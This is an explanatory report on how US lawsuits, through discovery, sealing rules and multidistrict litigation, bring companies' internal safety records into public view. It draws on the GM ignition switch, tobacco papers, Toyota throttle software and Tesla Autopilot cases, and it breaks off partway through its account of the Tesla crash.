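# Lawsuits as a Source of AI Safety Evidence: Discovery, Court Records and the Incentive to Keep Them

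## How does a company's private record become public through a lawsuit?

A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or selling a defective product, for which the injured person can sue for damages. In the United States, such suits give the injured person an unusually strong means of finding out what happened, because during a stage called discovery each side can compel the other to hand over documents and data and to answer questions under oath. Lawyers for smokers, drivers and families have used discovery to obtain companies' safety records, meaning any internal documents or data about a product's risks, from test results to messages in which employees argued about those risks. Some of those records later became public and changed what people knew about cigarettes, ignition switches, driver-assistance software and social media.

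Plaintiffs have begun to sue AI developers. These companies hold safety records, including the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. Whether a lawsuit can make these records public depends on procedural rules that were written long before AI and apply to every kind of product. The main ones are the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern lawsuits in US federal courts and have served as the model for most states' rules.

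An invented memo illustrates the process. In March 2021 an engineer at a company that makes electric space heaters emails her manager a two-page memo. She writes that in 3 of 40 endurance tests the cut-off switch stuck and the casing began to scorch. She recommends a better switch, at an extra $1.10 per heater. The company ships the heater unchanged. In January 2023 one of the heaters sets fire to a bedroom and burns a man sleeping there.

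### What the memo could prove

The man's lawyers would probably claim negligence, design defect and failure to warn. To prove negligence, he must show that the company owed him reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused his injury. A design defect claim is more about the product than the company's conduct. In many states he must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and in others that the heater was less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect. For failure to warn, he must generally show that the company knew or should have known of the danger, that it didn't warn adequately, and that a warning would have prevented the injury. The details vary by state, because even federal judges apply state law to these claims.

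The memo helps with all three. It establishes a date by which the company knew of the fault, and the $1.10 switch is an alternative design with a known price. The memo matters most for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Carelessness is rarely enough for these. Most states that allow them require something like malice or conscious disregard of a known danger, and many demand clear and convincing evidence of it. A jury can hardly find conscious disregard without learning what people at the company knew, and the proof of that is usually in the company's own files. *Litigating Platform Design* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) reviewed about 140 documents from ten technology cases and found that discovery in liability suits often centers on what the company knew about the risks and which safer designs it considered before launch.

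### Whether the memo still exists

A company's duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit becomes reasonably foreseeable, which can be well before anyone files one. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), an article in the law journal *Judicature*, the company must then suspend its routine deletion and issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter to the case. Before that point, it has no general duty to keep every email. If the heater company deletes all email after 18 months, it deleted the memo in September 2022, four months before the fire. It probably broke no rule, unless earlier complaints had already made a lawsuit foreseeable or a safety regulation required it to keep test records.

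Spoliation is destroying, altering or failing to preserve evidence that one had a duty to keep. Rule 37(e), in its present form since December 2015, sets the sanctions for losing electronic data. It applies only if the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep the data and nobody can restore or replace them, so it would not apply if a copy survived in the manager's mailbox. If the loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the memo was unfavorable, or enter judgment against the company, only if the company is found to have intended to deprive the other side of the data's use in the lawsuit.

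Bad faith in the loss of electronic records is hard to prove. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, one federal appeals court has held that even gross negligence is not enough, and another court refused to find bad faith where a company had destroyed documents under a routine retention policy. When bad faith is proven, the penalty can be large. In *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, a judge imposed a $3 million penalty after a senior executive deleted email in bad faith. Older law still applies to paper records. Several appeals courts had allowed jurors to infer that lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, even if the loss was merely negligent, and *Rule 37(e)*, another *Judicature* article, notes that the 2015 change did not alter the law on tangible evidence. In some courts, a company could therefore face a harsher penalty for carelessly shredding the only printed copy of a memo than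 for carelessly deleting the only electronic copy.

### From the company's files to the other side's lawyers

The burned man must sue before he has seen the memo. His complaint must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the company will usually answer with a motion to dismiss, arguing that even if those facts are true the law gives him no remedy. A fire investigator's finding that the switch had stuck would probably get a heater case past this motion. Software cases face more obstacles. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online platforms from much liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects some of what platforms publish. In *Breathitt County School District v. Meta Platforms* (2026), part of the litigation by school districts over social media addiction, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described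 which claims had survived these defenses. The districts could sue over weak age verification, weak parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account, but not over endless feeds or algorithms that promote addictive use.

Such a ruling also limits discovery to evidence that bears on the surviving claims. The social media companies argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred discovery into many of their features. Judges often hold back most discovery until they have decided the motion. If the buyer agreed to arbitration, the contract can stop the suit even earlier and send the dispute to a private arbitrator, usually with less discovery and no public file.

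Once the claim survives, the man's lawyers send a document request, perhaps for everything concerning failures of the cut-off switch. Under Rule 26, the material must be relevant to a claim or defense and not privileged, and the request must be proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, the parties' resources and their access to the information, how much the material would help to resolve the dispute, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit. *Guidelines and Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments to Achieve Proportionality* (Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies, 2015) reports that the proposal for this version of the rule drew more than 2,000 public comments, many of them expressing concern that the factors were ambiguous. The heater memo would easily meet the rule's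 requirements because it is short and central to the case, and the injured man has no other way to get it.

Discovery can still miss a relevant memo. The two sides negotiate over whose files the company must search (the custodians), for which years and with which search terms. If the list leaves out the engineer and her manager, or the terms include "fire" but not "scorch", the search will miss the memo. The Knight-Georgetown survey shows how hard companies fight over these limits. In the social media cases, YouTube wanted to search the files of its current chief executive but not those of his predecessor, who had been in charge during several major product launches and a 2019 enforcement action over children's privacy. The judge ordered it to search both. For Meta, the judge set start dates by feature: 2006 for Facebook's news feed, 2009 for the "like" button and 2012 for most other matters.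 If a company refuses to comply, the court can order it to produce the documents, hold it in contempt, or treat the disputed facts as established.

Privilege is the strongest ground for refusal. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material that a party prepares for litigation. Neither covers an engineer's memo to her manager about a switch, and copying in a lawyer would not by itself change that. Tests that the company's lawyers commission in order to advise on liability can be protected, however. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination suit over software for assessing job candidates, Workday withheld audits done at its lawyers' direction. The judge sided with Workday, reasoning that the plaintiffs might find the information in unprivileged documents. Privilege covers communications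 but not the underlying facts, so the engineer could not refuse to testify about the scorched casings merely because she had also described them to a lawyer. Under the crime-fraud exception, privilege does not cover legal advice that a client uses to further a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, similar misconduct. This issue has come up over lawyers' advice on Meta's research.

A company that withholds documents as privileged must list and describe them well enough for the other side to contest the claim. These lists often arrived late, when little time remained for a challenge. Since December 2025, the parties have had to plan early how and when they will supply these lists, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* (2025).

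If the company does hand the memo over, it will almost certainly do so under a protective order, a court order that limits who may see material exchanged in discovery. A judge may issue one for "good cause", and often the two sides draft it themselves and let each party mark its own documents confidential. The plaintiff's lawyers can then use the memo to prepare their case, but they cannot give it to a newspaper. The company can even object to their showing it to an expert. In a case about location data, Google opposed letting the plaintiffs share its most confidential material with their own computer scientist, and they needed the judge's permission.

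The Supreme Court approved such orders in *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984). The leader of a small religious group had sued two newspapers for defamation. The newspapers won access to the names of the group's donors through discovery and wanted to be free to publish them. The justices unanimously upheld an order forbidding publication. They reasoned that a litigant gets such information only because the rules compel the other side to give it up, and that discovery brings in much that is private or irrelevant. The Court wrote that pretrial depositions and written questions "are not public components of a civil trial". The order covered only what the newspapers had learned through discovery, so they could still publish the same facts if they found them elsewhere.

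The lawyers can also take the engineer's deposition, which is recorded testimony given under oath before trial. They will ask who else read the memo, what her manager replied and whether anyone priced the better switch. Her answers may matter more than the memo, since documents seldom record why a company did not act. Her employer's lawyer can tell her not to reveal privileged conversations, and judges sometimes excuse senior executives from testifying in depositions if they have no special knowledge of the facts. The protective order usually covers the transcript too.

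Many cases settle at this point. The company pays, the man agrees to keep the terms confidential, and his lawyers return or destroy the documents, as protective orders commonly require. A memo can therefore decide a lawsuit without anyone outside the case seeing it.

### From the court file to the public

The public has no general right to see documents the parties exchange with each other, but US courts presume that documents filed with them are open to the public. That presumption applies to the memo once someone files it, for example as an exhibit opposing the company's motion for summary judgment (a request that the judge decide the case without a trial). To keep the memo private, the company must then ask the judge to seal it.

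How hard it is to seal a court record depends on the court. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, generally requires a company to show "compelling reasons" for sealing. The company must support its reasons with specific facts, and the judge must weigh them against the public's interest and explain the result without relying on guesswork. Trade secrets can qualify, and so can material that would serve only to spread scandal or libel. A weaker "good cause" test applies to documents attached to motions on side issues, such as disputes over discovery.

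The Ninth Circuit considered where to draw the line between the two tests in *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group* (2016). Car owners had asked for an early order making Chrysler warn buyers about an alleged defect, and both sides had filed confidential documents under seal. A safety organization asked to see them. Chrysler argued that the strict test covered only motions capable of ending a case. Two of the three judges disagreed and held that the strict test applies whenever a motion is "more than tangentially related" to the merits. The dissenting judge objected that the decision gutted protective orders, which Chrysler should have been able to rely on when it handed the documents over. The majority replied that trial judges had already split on the question, so the outcome could hardly have surprised the company. Public access can conflict with discovery, because companies may fight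 harder over every request if they cannot trust the confidentiality they accepted in return for their documents.

The trial judge applied the strict test, examined twenty exhibits in private, and still kept parts of them sealed as trade secrets, including the performance standard for the suspect power system and the exact tests its parts had to pass. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group* (2018), more than two years after the car owners had settled. Such sealing seriously limits what court records can show about safety, because an outside engineer would need those details to judge whether the company had tested well enough.

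Other judges are less willing to seal records. In the *Breathitt* order of February 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to seal any of the cited documents merely because they were confidential or proprietary. She had warned the parties that she generally would not seal business information more than three years old on those grounds. Readers of the order can therefore see a 2015 message in which a Meta employee, discussing how to get teenagers to use the product at school, proposed to optimize for "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk". If the burned man's lawyers filed the 2021 memo before a judge with this approach today, its description of the scorched casings would probably become public, though the heater company might still argue for blacking out its test specifications.

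Plaintiffs often don't oppose sealing, because they want to win and have little reason to spend money on the public's behalf. An outsider usually has to ask the court to unseal the documents. *Public access right trumps parties' secrecy agreement* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2006) describes a case about alleged police corruption in Honolulu that ended in a settlement. Both sides had agreed to keep documents sealed, but a newspaper got them opened.

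If a case reaches trial, lawyers can show a company's internal memo to the jury in open court, which largely ends its secrecy. The judge can exclude the memo, for instance if it would prejudice the jury far more than inform them. But few civil cases reach trial, so most internal documents that become public do so through pretrial filings.

### One set of documents, many plaintiffs

Few people could afford this alone. Searching a large company's email and arguing over privilege can cost far more than one burn claim is worth. When a product has hurt many people, courts can coordinate the suits so that one judge handles them all before trial. In federal court this is called multidistrict litigation (MDL), and a 1968 statute lets a panel of judges transfer cases that share factual questions to a single court. MDL cases make up more than half of all pending civil cases in the federal courts, according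 to the law firm HSF Kramer's *New mass tort procedural rules have taken effect* (2025). The suits stay separate, and each plaintiff must still prove their own injury and its cause, but they all share the question of what the company knew and when. The heater company would search its files once, the engineer would normally testify once, and every plaintiff could use the results, including people who sue years later. The larger stakes also make a broad search easier to justify as proportional.

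The *MDL Statistics Report* (2026) from the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation lists 162 multidistrict proceedings on August 3, 2026, with 205,540 pending cases. Twenty-one of them held 94 percent of the cases, and the one on social media addiction had 3,137. Judges often schedule a few representative "bellwether" trials first, and the verdicts guide settlement talks for the rest. The public can see key documents in open court at these trials, even though thousands of the other plaintiffs will never have a trial. One large settlement can also close thousands of cases at once, with much of the shared material still under the protective order.

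### Suits by states, and other countries

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, can also sue. They usually rely on consumer protection laws, seek penalties and changes in conduct, and often do not have to prove that a particular person was injured. Most can demand documents before suing, whereas private plaintiffs usually have to sue first. An arbitration clause in a customer's contract does not normally bind them. They can also require a company to make documents public as a condition of settlement, as states have done with tobacco companies and with the consultants who advised opioid makers.

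Most other countries allow much less discovery than the United States. In Germany a party must largely prove its case with evidence it already has, and can ask the court to order production only of specific documents. England requires parties to disclose documents but has no routine pretrial depositions. A new EU rule expands disclosure in product cases, but not to the American level. People suing abroad can use a federal statute, section 1782 of title 28, to ask a US court to order a company located in the United States to produce evidence for the foreign case.

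## Why do lawsuits sometimes find hazards that regulators missed?

US law requires manufacturers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission promptly about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, so the invented heater company should probably have reported the sticking switch in 2021, two years before the fire. Real companies often fail to report. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal, the commission and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had fined at least 90 companies since 2009 for failing to meet safety-reporting requirements.

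### Wagner's argument

The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *When All Else Fails* (2006) that when manufacturers conceal the information needed to evaluate a product's safety, a lawsuit is sometimes the only way to make the product safer. She was disagreeing with most lawyers and most of the public, who assume that regulators do more for product safety than lawsuits do. Regulators do employ experts and can act before anyone gets hurt, whereas a court must wait for an injury and then ask a jury to judge the engineering.

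A manufacturer designs and tests the product and receives the complaints, so it usually learns of a danger first. But it also has reasons not to look too hard for dangers. Wagner argued in *Commons Ignorance* (2004) that environmental law fails to make companies assess the harm they may be causing, and penalizes those that do by regulating them more.

Regulators work largely from what manufacturers send them. As Mendelson (2008) put it in *The Omniscient Agency Myth*, agency officials can address only what they already know about. They know a product less well than its makers do, and they are short of staff and money. Mendelson cited a medical journal article showing that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) action on drug labels often trails the evidence by several years. Agencies, like plaintiffs, can demand documents, but they oversee thousands of products and deal with the same companies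 year after year. Safety Research & Strategies, a consulting firm that has worked for plaintiffs' lawyers, describes private dealings between the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and carmakers that include unofficial defect investigations.

An injured person's lawyer has only one product to investigate and usually works for a share of whatever the client recovers, which gives the lawyer a financial reason to look for damaging memos. In discovery, the lawyer gets the engineers' own emails rather than the summary the company chose to submit to regulators, and can pay an expert to take the product apart.

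Lawsuits expose hazards that regulators missed only under certain conditions. The injury must be serious enough to justify the cost of a suit, and someone must be able to trace it to the product. A pollutant that slightly raises the cancer risk of millions of people may produce no plaintiff. The law must also allow the claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), for example, the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of certain medical devices blocks many state-law suits over them. Finally, the lawyer's findings must reach someone who can act on them, which a protective order or confidential settlement can prevent.

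### The ignition switch

Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in March 2010 when her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt slid across a wet road and collided with another car. The police blamed her speed. Her parents' lawyer, Lance Cooper, obtained the data from the car's recorder, which showed that the key had moved from "run" to "accessory" seconds before the crash. This change shuts off the engine, cuts power assistance to the steering and brakes, and disables the airbags.

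NHTSA already had much of the evidence. In 2007 an official there proposed an investigation into airbags that had failed to inflate in Cobalts, but colleagues decided that the car's record did not stand out from those of similar models. They looked again in 2010 and reached the same conclusion. Investigators working for the agency had noted that the key was in the accessory position in a fatal 2006 crash in Wisconsin, but the agency's staff did not realize that this explained why the airbags had not inflated.

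Cooper hired an engineer, Mark Hood, to find out why the switch in Melton's car turned so easily. Hood bought a replacement from a dealer for about $30 and took both apart. The new one had a longer spring and plunger, so turning the key took more force. General Motors (GM) had changed the part without changing its number. Because of this, GM's own investigators had missed the change and could not understand why later Cobalts had fewer of these crashes. In an April 2013 deposition, the engineer responsible for the switch denied knowing of any change. Documents from the supplier later showed that he had approved it in 2006.

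The Meltons settled confidentially in September 2013 for $5 million. GM began a recall in February 2014, about ten months after the deposition, and soon widened it to about 2.6 million cars worldwide. It had linked 13 deaths to the switch. A compensation fund paid for by GM and run by an outside lawyer eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths, using a more lenient standard of proof than a court would. GM's lawyers had been settling suits over fatal Cobalt crashes for years. Bell's *Recalling the Lawyers*, an article on the case, remarks that the profession has given much less thought to lawyers' duties in dealing with agencies than to their duties in court.

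Reynolds (2017), in *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*, examined this recall alongside others that followed lawsuits, including the one for Takata airbags. *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a fact sheet from the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns to protect the right to sue, reports Reynolds's main result that recalls after litigation were on average four times larger than others, and that the vast majority involved more dangerous defects. This does not show how much the suits added, because lawyers prefer to sue over large and dangerous defects, and regulators might have caught some of these later.

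### The tobacco papers

The US surgeon general reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and in 1988 that nicotine is addictive. But officials did not know what the tobacco companies knew, and they had little power to find out, since Congress did not give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

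Minnesota sued the industry that August, together with the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, to recover the cost of treating smokers. Individual smokers had been suing since the 1950s and had collected almost nothing, partly because the companies could outspend them. The state could afford to keep going, and it had some idea of what to look for because a paralegal had just leaked thousands of pages from one company's files.

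The state's lawyers persuaded the judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, to make the companies hand over the computerized indexes they had built of their own files, which let the lawyers search what became about 35 million pages. The companies withheld many other documents as privileged. After reviewing more than 800 of these, Fitzpatrick said they showed a "conspiracy of silence and suppression of scientific research". In 1998 he ordered the release of about 39,000 more, largely under the crime-fraud exception. The papers covered the companies' work on nicotine, their interest in teenage smokers and their lawyers' control of research.

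Minnesota's lawsuit against the major tobacco companies settled in May 1998, just before the jury was due to deliberate, with $6.1 billion going to the state. The settlement required the companies to keep the documents in depositories open to the public, and a national settlement with 46 states later that year required them to put documents online. The University of California, San Francisco, has run a searchable archive since 2002, which now holds more than 14 million tobacco industry documents, including papers from later cases. The archive exists because a public official was the plaintiff and insisted on it. In 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on such documents when she ruled that the major companies had broken racketeering law.

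### Toyota's throttle software

*Bookout v. Toyota* is the nearest precedent for a dispute over an AI system. The alleged defect was in software and left no trace in the wreck, and outsiders could look for it only by reading code that Toyota kept secret.

In a car with an electronic throttle, a sensor reads the accelerator pedal's position and a computer controls how far the throttle opens. After four people died near San Diego in 2009 in a Lexus that would not stop, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the pedal or because the pedal could stick. Some drivers reported sudden acceleration that neither fault seemed to explain. NHTSA had little expertise in software, so in 2010 it asked NASA to investigate.

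NASA's engineers studied more than 280,000 lines of code and tested cars and components over about ten months. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic cause for the large, uncontrolled throttle openings that drivers described. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood told the public that no such cause existed. The engineers had written, more cautiously, that the system was too complex for anyone to prove that it could not fail, and that the lack of proof against it did not clear it.

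Hundreds of people were suing Toyota by then, and courts had coordinated many of the cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the source code under a protective order. Michael Barr, a specialist in the software that runs inside machines, led a team that read it in a secure room with no internet connection. They spent more than a year on it, longer than NASA had, and could also read code that NASA had not seen, from a second chip used for monitoring. Barr's report was about 800 pages long.

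An Oklahoma jury was the first to hear this analysis, in October 2013. In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway when her 2005 Camry failed to slow down. It left a skid mark about 150 feet long and hit an embankment. Bookout was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

Barr told the jury how the software could have caused this. The throttle computer ran many small programs, called tasks, which took turns. One task calculated how far the throttle should open and also ran the cruise control and many of the safety checks. Barr testified that if one bit of memory flipped from 0 to 1 or back, it could stop this task while the others kept running. The throttle could then stay open, and the checks meant to catch the fault would have stopped too. Such computers also have a "watchdog", a timer that restarts the machine unless the software keeps resetting it. In the Camry,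 a part of the software that kept working after a task had died reset the timer, so the watchdog would not restart the computer. The monitoring chip could still cut the engine, but if the driver already had a foot on the brake when the task died, it might not do so until the driver took the foot off completely, which a driver in a runaway car is very unlikely to do. Experts tested this by deliberately stopping the task in running Camrys.

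Barr also explained why NASA might have missed the problem. Toyota had told NASA that the software used at most 41 percent of the stack, a critical memory area whose overflow can corrupt neighboring data. Barr calculated 94 percent, without counting some functions that could use more. Toyota had also told NASA that the computer's memory had hardware to correct flipped bits, but Barr testified that the 2005 Camry's did not. If Barr was right, the regulator's study relied on wrong information from the manufacturer, the weakness that Wagner described.

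Nobody could show that a bit had flipped in Bookout's car, because a software task leaves no record when it dies. Toyota argued that she had pressed the wrong pedal, and that the experts had produced the failure only by injecting the fault themselves. The jurors had to decide what was more likely than not. They awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for others, which allowed them to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled before the jurors set an amount, and soon began talks to settle hundreds of similar suits.

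NHTSA did not change its conclusion, and Toyota never recalled the cars to replace the software. In 2014 the company agreed to pay $1.2 billion to resolve a criminal case, but that case concerned misleading statements about floor mats and sticking pedals. The engineering question remains open. Barr's testimony is public, along with edited slides that call the crucial task only "Task X" because its real name was confidential. A secrecy rule made Toyota willing to show its code to opponents, but it also keeps the code and the full report from the public, so independent engineers cannot check the analysis.

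### When lawsuits keep the hazard hidden

In the 1990s the tread began to peel off some Firestone tires at highway speed, most often on Ford Explorers, which then tended to roll over. Firestone settled many of the resulting lawsuits confidentially, and protective orders covered its records. By 1996 some plaintiffs' lawyers and a consultant working with them had recognized the pattern. They did not tell NHTSA because they feared that the agency would investigate, find no defect and weaken their cases. An insurance company researcher alerted the agency in 1998, after noticing 21 such failures, but the agency did not act. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2000, after a Houston television station reported on the failures and many complaints came in. Firestone recalled 6.5 million tires that August. NHTSA eventually linked 271 deaths to the failures.

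Wagner assumes that the plaintiff's motive to investigate benefits everyone. In the tire cases, the lawyers investigated, but their duty to their clients gave them a reason to keep quiet. Each new plaintiff's lawyer could learn from the earlier cases while people kept buying the tires.

Congress responded with a law in 2000 that requires carmakers and tire makers to report death claims and other early warnings to NHTSA. Regulators can also ask for material in court files. Victor Schwartz, a lawyer who defends companies, told Reuters that a protective order "cannot block the government", which can subpoena the material. But an agency has to know that the material exists before it can demand it. Reuters surveyed 17 federal departments and agencies, and none pointed to an explicit policy on getting evidence from court cases.

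### Are such finds worth the cost?

Suits come after the injury, and they are expensive. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), by Polinsky and Shavell, two economists who teach law, makes the best-known case against them. It found that transferring one dollar to an accident victim through the courts costs more than a dollar on average in legal expenses. Companies pass these costs on in prices. Hylton (2013), in *The Law and Economics of Products Liability*, described the complaint as being about a tax on products that supports a cumbersome litigation industry. Polinsky and Shavell argued that even a system that worked correctly, without the jury mistakes that critics commonly allege, would often add too little safety to justify its cost.

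Polinsky and Shavell argue that customers and regulators already punish dangerous products. Audi's US sales fell by 69 percent after reports in the 1980s that its cars accelerated on their own, even though a government study later blamed the drivers. Journalists and agencies have good reason to look for dangers in products that sell widely, so they reason that liability can reduce only the risks those pressures miss. They reviewed the few studies that tried to measure how much liability adds to safety. Liability costs for makers of small private planes rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate, which had been falling for years, fell more slowly afterward. Suits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year to 217 a year within a decade, and the vaccine stayed essentially the same. A statistical study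 of cars from 1950 to 1988 found that liability had no detectable effect on deaths.

Viscusi, another economist, reported mixed findings on liability in 2012. In research with Michael Moore, Viscusi found that low liability costs were associated with more spending on research and new products, while very high costs were associated with less. Industries with fast-changing technology also had higher liability costs relative to their sales, which would matter for any company selling something new. Viscusi acknowledged that it is hard to tell cause from effect in these figures.

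The tort scholars Goldberg and Zipursky replied in the same journal with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). They objected that the studies mostly compare stricter with milder liability, and that none tests what would happen if injured customers could not sue at all. Planes and vaccines are also unusual products, because plane buyers care a great deal about safety and biology leaves vaccine makers few alternative designs. Goldberg and Zipursky cited interviews from 1983 in which executives at large companies said liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, although they often found it unclear what the courts required. The two scholars also valued the ability of people wronged by a company to make it answer for their injuries, which accident statistics don't record.

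Goldberg and Zipursky argue that markets, regulators and courts depend on one another. A lawsuit may uncover the story that frightens customers or alerts an agency, so abolishing lawsuits would weaken the other two. They called this a "dependency cost". Firestone's worldwide tire sales fell by half, but only once the recall was under way, after the tires had killed people for years.

In a rejoinder, Polinsky and Shavell complained that their position had been exaggerated. They said they had never claimed that liability does nothing for safety, or that lawmakers should abolish it for every widely sold product, and that whether it is worthwhile depends on the product. In their original article, they had already conceded that publicity from lawsuits can strengthen market pressure and prompt regulators to act. They also wrote there that customers respond weakly when a harm is rare, delayed, hard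 to trace or concealed. Wagner expects lawsuits to matter most under similar conditions, so the two positions conflict less than their titles suggest.

People still disagree about how often lawsuits find hazards that regulators missed, and accident statistics are poorly suited to settle the question. GM's recall went through NHTSA, so a study comparing regulation with liability could easily credit the agency with lives that Hood's comparison of two switches helped to save. The statistics also wouldn't show where litigation had the opposite effect, as when Firestone's settlements kept a known danger hidden from NHTSA for years.

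## What have lawsuits revealed about driver assistance and self-driving cars?

A car with driver assistance can steer and control its speed, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. A self-driving car watches the road itself. The Society of Automotive Engineers rates automation on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver is still responsible for stopping at a stop sign even while the car steers. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, which means they need no human driver within the area and conditions that Waymo has set for them.

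After a crash with driver assistance switched on, the manufacturer can blame the driver for not watching the road. The injured people then need to know what the car detected, how it warned the driver, and whether the company knew that its customers were not paying attention. The manufacturer holds most of that evidence on its servers. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the first federal jury trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the plaintiffs tried to keep the scale of driving automation levels from the jury because Tesla did not use it in its advertising. Judge Beth Bloom let Tesla use the scale, noting in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine* that the plaintiffs' own experts used it.

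### The missing snapshot

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was on and limited to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo.

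Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had packed its camera video and sensor records into a single file, which Tesla calls a collision snapshot, and sent it to the company's servers. The servers automatically confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion, as Teslas routinely do, according to *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui. An unlinked file's contents generally stay in the computer's memory until something else overwrites them.

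Corporal David Riso, the Florida Highway Patrol's investigator, asked Tesla for help. According to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, an openly hostile account based on the trial transcripts, Riso testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and dictated what his letter should ask for. The letter did not cover the snapshot. In June 2019 Riso took two computers from the wrecked car to a Tesla service center. One ran the center screen, and the other ran Autopilot and still held the unlinked file. Riso testified that a technician there told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that statement after finding evidence that contradicted it.

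Benavides Leon's sister, Neima Benavides, sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued in August 2022. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), now public, describes the dispute that followed. In May 2023 the plaintiffs asked for the crash data and for an "augmented video", which Tesla makes from a snapshot to show what a car's systems were detecting and planning. Tesla found the forward camera's video and some logs but no snapshot. Its staff had searched by the identifier of the car's Autopilot computer and by that of the trip, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce whatever it had. In May 2024 Tesla told the court that it had no more log data to hand over.

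That August, the plaintiffs got the two computers back from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. They brought in a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected because starting it might install updates and overwrite the data they were looking for. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for copying its memory. In October 2024 the hacker opened the copy on a laptop and found the key data within minutes, including confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot on the night of the crash.

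Tesla then admitted that it had held the file all along, and called its failure to find the file a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. The plaintiffs did not believe this and asked the judge either to enter judgment against Tesla or to treat the car as defective without a trial on that question.

In April 2025 Judge Bloom refused to impose a severe penalty. A federal judge in Florida can usually impose the harshest penalties only after finding that a party acted willfully or in bad faith, that this harmed the other side's case, and that a lighter penalty would not be enough. Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data, and she was not persuaded that it had deliberately tried to destroy any. The plaintiffs had also weakened their request by finding the file, because they had the data three months before trial and the judge saw no serious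 harm to their case. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs of recovering and testing the snapshot, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

A Florida state judge took a harsher view of Tesla's conduct in a different crash case. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla repeatedly failed to hand over certain testing records, then produced 123,000 pages of them and related material in July 2025. That October, the judge found that Tesla had willfully or deliberately disregarded discovery orders from 2023. Electrek later mistakenly attributed this finding to the Key Largo case, where Judge Bloom had found only negligence.

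### What the data showed

In *Bookout v. Toyota*, the alleged software fault left no trace in the wrecked car, but McGee's Tesla had recorded much of what it detected. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the line painted on the road in front of it, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It neither sounded an alarm nor braked, although its collision warning and emergency braking could both work at speeds of up to 90 mph.

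The plaintiffs played jurors a video, built from the recovered data, in which the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, those distances left roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also argued that the logs showed the radar first detected the Tahoe at more than 350 feet, nearly four seconds before impact. The video shows the car planning a path straight through the Tahoe. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash, displaying a visual alert but recording no reason.

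Tesla counted five warnings to McGee in the 75 seconds before the crash. According to the judge's order, one of them came 66 seconds before the crash and told him that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. The order lists no other warning until the one that came when Autopilot shut off.

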